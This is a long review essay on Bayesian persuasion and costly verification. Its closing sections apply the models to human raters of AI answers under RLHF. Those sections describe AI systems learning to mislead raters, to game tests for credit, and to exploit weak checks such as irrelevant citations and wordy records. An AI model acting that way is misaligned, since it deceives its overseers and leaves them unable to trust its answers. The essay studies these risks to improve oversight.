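If the teacher shows the student everything, the student learns all of it when λ is at most 0.5. Just above 0.5, he switches to his two piles, and his average error jumps from 0 to 0.222. The error stays there until λ passes 2, when he stops studying. The teacher can do better than showing him everything at any λ between 0.5 and 2.

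### From downplaying to exaggerating

When λ is only a little above 0.5, the teacher's best plan is to list a few of the true and false statements as uncertain, which Lipnowski and colleagues call downplaying the state. The student still answers 0 to anything on the uncertain list, because the added true and false statements balance out, so his answers for "true" and "uncertain" remain 1 apart. But the beliefs behind those answers are now closer together, so he needs less effort to tell the two messages apart. The teacher moves just enough statements to make that effort worthwhile.

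At λ = 0.7 she has to move 14 percent of the true and false statements, and his average error is 0.09. As λ rises she has to move more of them, until at λ = 0.857 she is listing a quarter of them as uncertain and his average error has reached 0.167. At that point she changes to the opposite plan, which is to exaggerate the state by listing the uncertain statements as true. (Listing them all as false would do equally well.)

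| λ | Teacher's best plan | Average error if she shows everything | Average error under her plan | Student's total loss if she shows everything | Student's total loss under her plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Show everything | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | List 14% of true and false statements as uncertain | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1 | List all uncertain statements as true | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
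| 1.8 | List 79% of uncertain statements as true and 21% as false | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Above 2 | Nothing she can do will get him to study | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The average squared error is the same just before and just after the switch at 0.857. Under downplaying, the student gets one statement in six wrong, each by a full point, while under exaggeration he gets two in three wrong, each by half a point. A teacher whose exam gave marks only for exactly correct answers would prefer downplaying here, because it leaves fewer wrong answers. The point at which she should switch, and perhaps whether she should switch at all, therefore depends on how the exam is marked.

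The error then stays at 0.167 until λ reaches 1.5. Above 1.5, the student would ignore a plan that put all the uncertain statements on one side, so the teacher moves some of them to the other. By the time λ reaches 2, she divides them evenly, just as he would have done himself, and withholding no longer gains her anything.

Lipnowski and colleagues solve the three-state model for any prior and find the same plans in the same order. The outer limits are always 0.5 and 2, but the points at 0.857 and 1.5 depend on how common each kind of statement is.

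### If the receiver's effort counts

Arguably, a well-meaning teacher would count the student's effort as part of his welfare. If she did, she would show him everything. A student with all the material can always ignore the parts she would have left out, or blur them as she would have. If he studies differently, he must prefer the result, effort included. This argument holds for any number of states and any cost of attention, as long as he can skim freely.

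The table supports this, since the student's total loss is never lower under the teacher's plan. At λ = 1, her plan lowers his error by 0.056 and raises his effort by 0.111. At λ = 1.8, his total loss is 0.67, exactly what it would be if he hadn't studied. The teacher has made the material only just worth reading, much as the prosecutor does with his file when the judge must pay a flat fee to open it.

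So withholding benefits whoever cares about the decision but doesn't do the reading. Sometimes that is only the sender, but often the receiver decides on behalf of other people, who bear the consequences of her mistakes and none of her effort. Suppose each of the student's errors hurt someone else as much as it hurt him. At λ = 1, listing the uncertain statements as true would then do exactly as much good as harm, and if the errors hurt others more than they hurt him, it would do good overall.

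Juries are a natural case, because jurors examine the evidence but defendants suffer from the mistakes. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a model by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012) in which a judge decides which pieces of evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors then choose which of those to examine at a cost. In some of the 2012 paper's examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

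One can also defend withholding on paternalistic grounds, since the student may later be glad that he was made to work. This defense requires the teacher to know better than the student does how much his effort should count. At λ = 1, her plan is better for him than showing everything only if his effort really matters less than half as much as he thinks.

### What an omission says about the sender

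With more than one issue, a sender who withholds information may still want the receiver to decide correctly. The teacher, for example, wants only correct answers, yet she withholds information at every λ between 0.5 and 2.

Even a one-sided omission is little evidence that the sender wants to push the receiver's beliefs in one direction. At λ = 1, the teacher describes every uncertain statement as true and none as false, but she could equally well have done the reverse, and her student's answers still average zero, as they should. Someone who saw her lesson plan without knowing the model might wrongly think she wanted him to believe things.

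When there are only two states and the receiver can skim, a sender who wants correct decisions has no reason to withhold anything. If the prosecutor's file in that case omits something that would have changed how often the judge was right, his aims differ from hers. If she had to read the file in full or not at all, the well-meaning clerk could have left out the same thing.

A complete disclosure does not show that the sender means well, either. In the model of *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, a firm that must disclose financially relevant information may deliberately overload its customers so that they miss it.

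A better test is whether the receiver would decide more accurately with all the evidence. The teacher's student would do worse, with an average error of 0.22 instead of 0.17. The judge who reads the prosecutor's file at a Shannon cost with λ = 0.2 would err less than 1 percent of the time instead of 21 percent. One could run this test without knowing the sender's motives, by giving some receivers the edited evidence and others the full evidence.

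The test can still misclassify a well-meaning sender as a bad actor if she misjudges the receiver's attention. If the teacher believes that λ is 1 when it is really 0.4, she will list the uncertain statements as true, and her student's average error will be 0.167 when it could have been zero.

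## Do people check and discount evidence as the models predict?

The limit on the sender's gain assumes a receiver who knows how the sender produces his evidence, updates her beliefs correctly, and checks whenever a check is worth its cost. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying people, often students, to play sender and receiver. When players depart from the theory, the most a real sender could gain may be higher or lower than this limit.

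### A plan the sender may not follow

The prosecutor's evidence persuades the judge only because she knows his plan and knows he will carry it out. In *Costly verification and commitment in persuasion* (Zhou, 2023), the sender announces a plan that doesn't fully bind him, so the receiver can't be sure he will follow it, but she can pay to verify what he did. Zhou's theory predicts that easier verification helps a great deal when commitment is weak and very little when it is strong.

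In the prosecutor example, suppose his announced plan binds him in 40 percent of cases and he incriminates everyone in the rest. Even if the plan incriminates only the guilty, 72 of every 100 defendants look guilty but only 30 are, so the judge acquits them all. If she could find out which files he prepared as announced, she would convict the 12 guilty defendants in that group. She would therefore pay up to 12/72, or about 0.17, to check each incriminating file. If the plan always binds him, the check is worthless because she already knows that he followed it.

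Zhou's experiment supports this pattern. Easier verification significantly improved the transmission of information when commitment was low and the cost wasn't high, but it had a limited effect when commitment was high. However, receivers gave less weight than the theory predicts to the difference between a sender who was bound by his plan and one who wasn't.

This mistake can help or hurt the sender, depending on how often his plan actually binds him. Suppose the judge can't check and treats every prosecutor as bound in 70 percent of cases. The prosecutor does best to announce a plan that incriminates about 13 innocent people per hundred defendants, so that she thinks an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the plan actually binds him in 40 percent of cases, she convicts 77 percent of defendants and his gain is 0.47, although a judge who knew this would acquit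 everyone. If it always binds him, she convicts 43 percent and his gain is 0.13, compared with 0.30 against a judge who trusted him fully. The theoretical limit on the sender's gain is therefore too low when he has little commitment and too high when he has a lot.

The senders in Zhou's experiment generally anticipated what receivers would actually do and chose their best response. The large gain at weak commitment is therefore a practical concern, because a sender who notices that receivers trust him too much can exploit that trust.

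In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego also found that people respond to commitment in the predicted direction but not always by the predicted amount. Their theory predicts that the effect of commitment reverses depending on whether the sender can lie. If he can, commitment makes his messages more informative, since nobody would believe him otherwise. If he can only disclose facts or stay silent, commitment makes his messages less informative, because it lets him keep quiet without arousing suspicion. Their subjects' behavior broadly matched both predictions, although some senders showed what Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness, which distorted how much they communicated.

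### Two mistakes in updating

Zhou finds the receivers' weak response consistent with two well-known errors, base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to the prior) and conservatism (changing one's beliefs too little in response to evidence).

One can describe both errors by altering Bayes' rule. A correct judge multiplies the prior odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio of the file, which is how many times more often a guilty defendant gets such a file than an innocent one. The prior odds are 3 to 7, and the prosecutor's original incriminating file has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so she ends up at even odds. A judge who makes mistakes might instead use

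posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b,

where a below 1 represents base-rate neglect and b below 1 represents conservatism. The table shows the prosecutor's best result against a judge who makes one or both errors, with a or b equal to 1/2. He knows about her errors, and his evidence is free to produce.

| Judge's error | Sender's gain if she can't check | Sender's gain if she can check for 0.2 |
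|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.46 | 0.115 |
| Conservatism | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.019 |

Base-rate neglect makes the limit too low. The judge gives too little weight to the fact that most defendants are innocent, so weaker evidence convinces her. Conservatism makes the limit too high, because the prosecutor needs much stronger evidence to convince her.

If she makes both errors to the same degree and can't check, they cancel exactly. She is less sure than she should be about everything, but she still thinks guilt more likely than not for the same files as a correct judge. The errors no longer cancel once she can check for 0.2, because she then convicts without checking only if she is at least 80 percent sure, and she rarely feels that sure. She therefore pays for checks that a correct judge wouldn't buy, unless the prosecutor improves his evidence.

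We therefore can't tell from Zhou's result alone which way the limit is wrong. That depends on which error is stronger and, for a receiver who can check, also on the fee.

### Senders who don't lie more

Min and Ederer showed that, in theory, a sender can cancel the effect of a device that flags false statements by lying more. Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested such a device with 240 students at Utah State University. A ball was drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The sender chose a rule for how often to report each color truthfully. The receiver saw his rule, the message it produced and any flag, then guessed the ball's color. The receiver earned $2 if she was right, and the sender earned $2 if she guessed red.

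The device flagged a false message with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on the treatment, and sixty students took part in each of the four treatments. They kept the same role for twenty paid rounds but changed partners at random. The receiver always saw the sender's rule, so the experiment tests whether she can update from it, not whether she can work it out.

In equilibrium, the sender calls half of the blue balls red if no device flags his lies, and all of them red if the device catches half of his lies. If it catches 75 percent, he calls 93 percent of the blue balls red and about half of the red balls blue. Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful rise or fall in lying across the four treatments.

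The next table shows how much this could matter. The last column shows the case where the sender always calls half of the blue balls red and never calls a red ball blue, whatever the device does, and the receiver updates correctly.

| Chance that a lie is flagged | Blue balls called red in equilibrium | Sender's gain in equilibrium | Sender's gain if he doesn't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
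| 0.25 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 93% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If the sender doesn't adjust, flags protect the receiver as well as random audits do, and the equilibrium gain is too high at every positive detection rate. With about thirty senders in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a small rise in lying, but it is much less likely to have missed a rise from lying about half of the blue balls to lying about all of them.

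Flags can help a sender who keeps lying at the same rate, though, if he had been lying too much to be believed. If he called 80 percent of the blue balls red without any flags, a receiver who updated correctly would ignore him and always guess blue. If a device flagged half of these lies, an unflagged "red" would be true 56 percent of the time, so she would start to believe it. She would also gain, because she would be right 73 percent of the time instead of 67.

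For messages without a flag, Samad and Rentschler calculated the correct posterior in each situation, allowing for the fact that a missing flag makes a message more credible. The higher the posterior for a color, the more often receivers guessed that color, as one would expect if most of them updated sensibly. In equilibrium, however, everyone switches to red as soon as red is as likely as blue. The share guessing red rose gradually instead, which means that some people still guessed blue after that point.

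Gradual responses can greatly reduce a sender's gain if he designs his evidence for the exact threshold. Suppose that only half of all judges convict when they are 50 percent sure of guilt, and 90 percent convict when they are 75 percent sure. The prosecutor's original evidence would then win convictions in 30 percent of cases instead of 60, and his gain would be zero. He would do better to make his incriminating files 75 percent reliable, which would win convictions in 36 percent of cases and give him a gain of 0.06. The limit is therefore too high for judges who respond this way.

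### Why senders hold back

Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders may dislike lying, or may not expect receivers to notice what a missing flag implies. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) offer another explanation in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*. In their experiment, senders recorded true and false video messages about news events, and wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. Given an incentive to lie, most senders still told the truth when their task was to persuade receivers, but most lied when they didn't have to persuade anyone.

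A general dislike of lying would not explain that difference. But people on video may worry that their face or voice will reveal a lie. A written message about the color of a ball carries no such risk, so the same belief may not explain what happened in the urn game.

How long the receiver stays protected depends on why senders hold back. A sender who dislikes lying may keep holding back, but one who has misjudged his audience can learn. A company that tests thousands of advertisements has far more chances to learn than a student has in twenty rounds.

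*Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) tested a fact-checker that deletes false messages instead of flagging them. The sender, who represents a media firm, chose how accurate his message would be, from 50 to 100 percent, and paid more for higher accuracy. The receiver saw the message and its accuracy, then decided whether to affirm the message. She won $10 for affirming a true message and lost $10 for affirming a false one. The sender earned $10, before his costs, whenever she affirmed. In one treatment, a fact-checker deleted a quarter of false messages before the receiver saw them. After a deletion, the sender had to choose an accuracy again and pay for another message.

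Here too, the sender could rely on the fact-checker to remove some false messages. If the receiver affirms only messages that are at least 60 percent likely to be true, the sender needs an accuracy of 60 percent without a fact-checker but only 53 percent with one. Rentschler and Samad found no difference in the accuracy senders chose with and without a fact-checker. The messages that reached receivers were more accurate with a fact-checker, but only because it had removed some of the false ones.

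Adding a second sender had a much larger effect. When two senders competed for one receiver, both chose much higher accuracy than a sender without a rival. Adding the fact-checker to this competition led senders to spend less on accuracy, so better checking can change the evidence that senders provide.

### Do buyers look harder when sellers have more reason to cheat?

Unlike the experiments above, one at the University of Hamburg required the receiver to make a mental effort to learn the facts. Its 238 participants played first as sellers and then, for sixteen rounds, as buyers. A product was worth either 100 or 50 points to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller knew the value and charged either 50 or 25 points. Products worth 100 were automatically priced at 50, so the seller decided only how often to charge 50 for a product worth 50.

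The buyer saw the price and had two minutes to work out the value by adding up twenty positive and negative numbers. She earned the value minus the price if she bought, and 12.5 points if she rejected the offer. The experimenters changed only what a rejected seller received, either 0 or 20 points. Since the buyer's own payoffs stayed the same, she had a reason to attend more closely in the 20-point treatment only if she realized that a seller with less to lose from a rejection would cheat more often.

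Buyers at least partly realized this. The next table's results on mistakes all come from the last eight rounds, after buyers had gained some experience.

| | Rejected seller gets 0 | Rejected seller gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad products offered at the high price | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Buyers' estimate of that share | 50.8% | 61.8% |
| Good products rejected at the high price | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Bad products accepted at the high price | 18.2% | 13.7% |

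The evidence that buyers paid closer attention when sellers had more reason to cheat is suggestive but not strong. The fall in wrongful rejections is statistically significant, but the fall in wrongful acceptances is not. The two groups also differed by chance in arithmetic skill and in how many people had come with a friend. After adjusting for both differences, buyers' error rate was 4.7 percentage points lower when sellers had more reason to cheat. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level after accounting for repeated choices by the same person.

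If the reported rates are right, the effect helps buyers. Wrongful acceptances fell from about 5.5 to 4.9 per hundred high-priced offers, even though sellers cheated more. If buyers had kept accepting bad products at the old rate, the number would have risen to about 6.5. If buyers ignored the seller's incentives in this way, the theoretical limit would be too low.

### Buyers who reject too much

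The Hamburg buyers also made the mistake of rejecting some high-priced offers. This protected them from bad products, but they would have earned more points by accepting every high-priced offer. Accepting one earns the buyer 50 points if the product is good and nothing if it is bad, so a buyer who wants only points should accept whenever she is at least 25 percent sure that it is good. The high-priced offers that buyers rejected were good 42 percent of the time when a rejected seller got nothing, and 29 percent of the time when he got 20 points.

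The experimenters explain the buyers' choices by a dislike of accepting unfair offers. This explanation works if accepting a bad product at the high price feels at least as bad as losing 14.7 points. Buyers would then insist on being about 42 percent sure that the product is good. A theory that counts only money leaves out this stricter standard and so sets the limit too high. Sellers in this game would even have done better with fully informed buyers. They lost more than ten acceptances per hundred high-priced offers to buyers' mistakes in the first treatment, and about seven in the second.

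The Shannon cost also fails one of its tests. It implies that if a buyer gives the product any attention, her posterior when she rejects it should be the same in both treatments. High-priced products were worse on average when sellers had more reason to cheat, so by this prediction buyers in that treatment should have rejected more of the good ones. They instead rejected fewer, and were better informed both when they accepted and when they rejected.

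Their choices fit a model in which the cost of learning doesn't depend on what the buyer believes beforehand, which is plausible when the task is adding up twenty numbers. A flat checking fee doesn't depend on those beliefs either, so the Shannon formula may give too low a limit when learning costs little.

The Hamburg experiment can't show how people respond to higher stakes, because the buyer's payoffs never changed. In experiments where people work alone on problems that require attention, they become more accurate when more money depends on the answer, but by less than the Shannon model predicts. A receiver with more to lose would then be harder to fool, though not by as much as the model predicts.

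### When the receiver has to work out what the other side is doing

The Hamburg buyers were unusually well prepared, since they had played the seller themselves and had practiced buying from a seller who used their own strategy. In another experiment, two players each decided whether to study a deal that would go through only if both accepted it. They almost entirely ignored how much the other player was likely to learn, but responded appropriately when the experimenters gave them correct information about it. They could weigh the value of attention well enough but had trouble predicting what the other player would do.

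This failure may make the limit too low for an inexperienced receiver, who won't pay for a check if she doesn't realize how weak the evidence is. Telling her how often similar claims are false could then protect her more than lowering the fee she pays to check.

Senders can also directly change how much effort the receiver needs. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) let senders make the state harder to read, and found that they did so strategically. Taken together, the receivers' choices were consistent with adjusting their attention optimally to obscured messages. *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, by Zhou, reports related work with Collin Raymond in which senders have to describe irrelevant details along with the fact that matters. In theory, some extra detail makes communication more truthful when memory is limited. In the experiments, too much detail reversed the gains,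 and people were willing to pay to avoid the complexity, so attention was a burden for them even though they weren't charged for it.

Experiments based on Glazer and Rubinstein's two-part claims allowed one check per claim. Some receivers chose which part to verify, while others had to leave that choice to the sender. The two groups' payoffs did not differ significantly. In both treatments, the best reply to the senders' actual behavior was close to the rule that Glazer and Rubinstein had derived for a receiver who can commit. That rule would therefore have worked well against these senders, even though the senders did not play exactly as the theory assumes.

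## What do the models say about people who rate AI answers?

Companies train AI systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they approved more likely. Usually a second system, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and replaces the raters for most of the training. A rater deciding whether an answer is right is in much the same position as the judge. She wants to approve only right answers, the evidence in front of her comes from the system she is judging, and finding out more takes time.

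### The rater as a receiver

In this version of the model, the state is whether the answer is right, and the prior is the share of answers that are right. The experiment is how the system's arguments, quotations and links differ between right and wrong answers. Opening the sources and comparing them with the answer counts as checking, and following a long argument counts as reading.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for this interpretation directly. It describes RLHF as the process that shapes a system's text into the signal most likely to persuade a rater who updates her beliefs correctly. This argument supports using the model but does not test it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the same framework to measure how well language models persuade.

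The assumption that a sender commits to a rule fits AI systems better than it fits most human senders. A system's parameters stay fixed while people rate a batch of its answers, so its rule can't change from one question to the next.

The largest assumption is that a trained system behaves like a sender who optimizes against the rater. The prosecutor calculates the judge's threshold from the judge's fee and stake. Training relies only on the ratings, so it could find a rater's threshold only by trial and error, and the evidence would sometimes be weak enough that she checks. Even a well-trained system would therefore face some checks, while the prosecutor faces none. Training may also stop long before it reaches the threshold, or follow a reward model that predicts the ratings badly.

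The model also assumes the share of right answers is fixed. The prosecutor can't change who is guilty, but an AI system can win approval by answering correctly. Training on approval may therefore make a system more accurate, more persuasive or both. The persuasion model applies best to questions that the system can't answer reliably.

The limit of πc/(1 − c) on the sender's gain assumes that the rater knows how often wrong answers come with convincing evidence, but nobody tells her this.

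### The rater's own stake

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes $2 worth of a rater's time and a wrong decision costs her $5, perhaps in lost bonuses. The ratio of checking cost to stake is c = 2/5 = 0.4. If 30 percent of answers are right, the system's gain can be at most 0.3 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.2, which means that in every hundred answers she approves the thirty right ones and up to twenty wrong ones. If she couldn't check, the gain could reach 0.3.

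Suppose that each wrong answer she approves costs the people who later rely on it $500. That loss doesn't change the limit, because she compares the price of a check with what she herself might lose. If she bore the $500, c would be 0.004, and she would approve about one wrong answer for every 800 answers.

Her employer could raise her stake by reviewing her work. If he re-examines one decision in ten and withholds $100 for each mistake he finds, a wrong decision costs her $10 on average. The limit then falls from 0.2 to 0.075, as it would if a check took $1 of her time instead of $2. A rater who earns a flat fee for work that nobody reviews has no financial reason to check anything.

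A prior of 0.3 is low for many everyday questions. If the system were right 80 percent of the time, the rater with $5 at stake would expect to lose only $1 by approving an answer blindly. She would approve everything without looking at the evidence, and a check would protect her only if it cost less than $1.

Experimental evidence indicates that the rater's own stake matters. In one of the five studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 114 people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. They accepted wrong suggestions less often when more money was at stake. This tests the prediction directly because the experimenters set the bonus. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) are only compatible with the prediction. Users of AI agents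 said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes and the time they had, though some also noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) suggests that people who bear only part of the harm may not always check too little. In its model, firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an AI agent to get credit for code that doesn't do its job. More verification makes the agents put less effort into chasing a score. Yet unless AI use carries a common risk, welfare would rise if all the firms cut their verification slightly from the level each had chosen for itself. Welfare would also rise if firms moved some spending from AI capacity to verification, so the benefit of extra checking depends on what the firm gives up to pay for it.

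### What a quotation lets the rater check

When an answer links to a document and quotes it exactly, the rater can search the document for the quoted words in seconds, and a program can do it at almost no cost. Checking whether the answer omitted something may require reading the whole document, or other documents that the answer doesn't mention.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) evaluates AI systems that answer clinical questions with quotations from medical guidelines. It checks whether each claim has a citation, whether the quoted words appear in the source, and whether they fully support the claim. A simple program can check whether the words appear, but judging support takes a language model whose verdicts people have validated. None of these checks covers other passages that limit the claim, such as an exception for patients with kidney disease.

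An answer that quotes a source is right only if the passage exists, supports the claim, and isn't overturned by something the system omitted. Checking that the quotation exists therefore tests only one of these conditions. Carroll and Egorov's condition implies that one check can't reveal everything when each good part counts only if the others are good too.

A free check on quotations may not reduce the number of wrong answers the rater approves. In the $2 illustration, the system needs convincing evidence for twenty of the seventy wrong answers in every hundred. Suppose a program removes every answer with an invented quotation. If at least twenty of the wrong answers can be backed by a real but misleading passage, training could replace the invented quotations with selective ones, and the gain would stay at 0.2. If only ten can, the gain falls to 0.1. Such a program should therefore help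 more with names and dates than with medical questions where studies conflict.

If a rater checks only the claims that come with links, training can leave errors in the claims without links. Glazer and Rubinstein's coin toss suggests choosing at random from all the claims. Any claim might then be checked, but if one of an answer's ten claims is false, a single random check will still miss it nine times out of ten.

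*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person with a limited budget who questions a system and checks the details it supplies. More checks make her less likely to accept a wrong answer, but also less likely to accept a right one, because a right answer can fail a check too. Suppose the checks are independent, a wrong answer passes each one with probability 0.6 and a right answer with probability 0.98, and she accepts only if every check succeeds. She then needs at least six checks to accept no more than 5 percent of wrong answers, and can make at most eight if she wants to accept at least 85 percent of right ones.

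In that theory, the protection against wrong answers holds however the system adapts, even if training has produced a skilled persuader. But it depends on how reliably people carry out each check, which the paper leaves unmeasured.

### Long answers

An answer can also take effort to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. The studies found that people missed small but consequential errors even though the evidence was in front of them, in a wordy record of the agent's steps.

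Making a record easier to read can lead a system to supply weaker evidence if the rater rejects whatever she hasn't read, as with the prosecutor's file, so the theory doesn't imply that shorter records always help. If she approves whatever she hasn't read, a system trained on her approvals may benefit from being hard to follow, like the secretive founder in Linhares and Monte's model.

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates that length has a clear advantage in human votes on research questions, and finds no significant effect for its measure of differences in content. Raters may be impressed by text they haven't read closely, but longer answers may also be more complete in ways the content measure didn't capture.

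### How often people open the sources

Google shows some users an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a source cited in the overview in 1 percent of their visits to such pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview. The data are observational, so they don't show that the overviews caused the difference.

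Chatbot users check somewhat more. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent, the highest rates among the systems compared.

Users who rarely check references aren't necessarily careless. The judge never checked, but would have started if the prosecutor's evidence had got worse. To tell whether users are careless, we would need to know whether they would also start checking when the references are bad.

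Several findings suggest that raters would often misunderstand the system's experiment. Users in the chatbot study were about as satisfied, and checked about as little, when the references were less accurate. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. A rater who trusts an answer more because of an irrelevant link has misunderstood the experiment, so the limit on the system's gain no longer protects her. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

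The same mistake appears in the kind of data companies can use for training. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from AI systems that search the web. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones, with estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training on those preferences would reward a system for adding citations, even irrelevant ones.

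But raters don't always make this mistake. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports that voters clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. The human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* preferred fewer citations to more, and penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Raters can notice such a mismatch without opening any sources, so the penalty is consistent with the idea that they punish errors that are easy to find. The result doesn't test that idea, though, because nobody varied how hard the mismatches were to see.

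Even frequent checking may do little to improve accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but those who opened more outside pages were not more accurate. The chatbot's answer had shaped what participants expected to find, and some went back to the same chatbot to check its answer.

### Whether faster checking catches more errors

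Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to explain why most earlier experiments had found that an AI's explanations did nothing to stop people from accepting its mistakes. They suspected that checking the explanations took almost as much effort as doing the task. In their maze experiments, a highlighted path made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but only in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work. The same path written out as "left, up, right" didn't help. When the interface also used blue to mark the part of the path after it crossed a wall, none of the fifteen people shown this accepted a wrong suggestion.

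These results support the prediction that people check more when checking is easier. However, whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation contained the proof, because every wrong path went through a wall. A real system's explanation may hide the mistake instead.

Three newer experiments timed people as they judged answers to more realistic questions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people whether details that an AI had extracted from science articles were correct. Each participant saw the whole article, the three paragraphs that a search algorithm found most relevant, or an explanation written by a language model. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) asked 63 students to judge reasoning from language models. Half of them saw colored highlights that linked steps in the answer to facts in the question. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool of that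 name with 14 people who were checking the work of AI agents on websites. The tool shows the live web pages behind an answer, with the relevant parts highlighted.

| Experiment | What people saw | Cost it lowers | Seconds per judgment | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Whole article | Baseline | 46 | 26% |
| | Three retrieved paragraphs | Checking | 33 | 19% |
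| | AI explanation, without the article | Replaces checking with reading | 25 | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plain reasoning | Baseline | 62 | 28% |
| | Highlighted reasoning | Reading | 47 | 45% |
| *HANSEL* | Answer, links and record of steps | Baseline | 168 | 39% |
| | Live, highlighted pages as well | Both | 130 | 32% |

(The error rates for Irons and colleagues follow from the reported averages for acceptance and accuracy, given that 30 percent of the answers were wrong. In the first and third experiments, the times cover only judgments that people got right.)

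Every aid saved time, but not every aid helped people catch errors. The retrieved paragraphs cut the time by more than a quarter without making people miss more errors. The AI explanations cut it by almost half, but people then accepted most of the wrong answers. The system's gain, defined as the share of answers accepted minus the share that were right, was 0.165 with the explanations and 0.015 with the whole article.

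The paragraphs came from the article itself, whereas the explanations came from a model instructed to justify each answer. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answers, so participants were in effect reading arguments for the answers while believing they were independent checks.

Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rating the accuracy of AI-written sentences relied too much on an assistant when it showed its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence. They didn't rely on it too much when it showed only evidence or search results, though they may have ignored the search results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people making decisions about tutoring relied more on an AI's wrong suggestions when it gave written reasoning, while highlighting had no significant effect.

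The result for highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the models. On a set of answers, half of them wrong, average accuracy fell from about 76 percent without highlights to about 70 percent with them. The highlighted answers were otherwise identical to the plain ones, so a rational reader could have read them just as carefully, and making them easier to read shouldn't have made her less accurate. The most likely explanation is that the highlights also made the answers look more trustworthy.

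Highlights may still be useful if most answers are right. Participants recognized right answers 84 percent of the time with highlights and 79 percent without. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only when more than about three quarters of the answers are right. The true threshold could be quite different, because the gain on right answers was small compared with the variation between participants.

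For *HANSEL*, the saving in time is well established, but the improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants also became much more confident, rating their certainty at 6.1 out of 7 instead of 4.8. The tool found 86 percent of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, so a user who looks only at the pages it selects will miss about one relevant page in seven.

Shorter evidence is especially risky when an answer draws on a whole document. For lists and summaries, Irons and colleagues found that people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an AI explanation, and somewhat more accurate than people with the retrieved paragraphs. None of the aids in the table searches for evidence against the answer, although such a search would make omissions easier to find. Irons and colleagues mention explanations that give arguments for and against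 a claim. In earlier work, these reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

### Systems trained on approval

All of these experiments changed how people checked the AI's answers but kept the answers the same. The persuasion models predict that the answers themselves will change when checking gets easier.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of a system that adapted. The researchers compared language models before and after RLHF, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long stories and by 18.3 percent on programming problems. We would expect this if training had produced a sender that exploited the raters' limited time.

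Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. The system usually had no way to find the right answer and would have earned no extra reward for it, so training could improve little except how convincing it sounded.

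When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the settings and didn't rerun the part with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question only how strongly ordinary training brings it out. Their result fits the earlier point that a system can earn approval by being right, which matters most when it has the information it needs.

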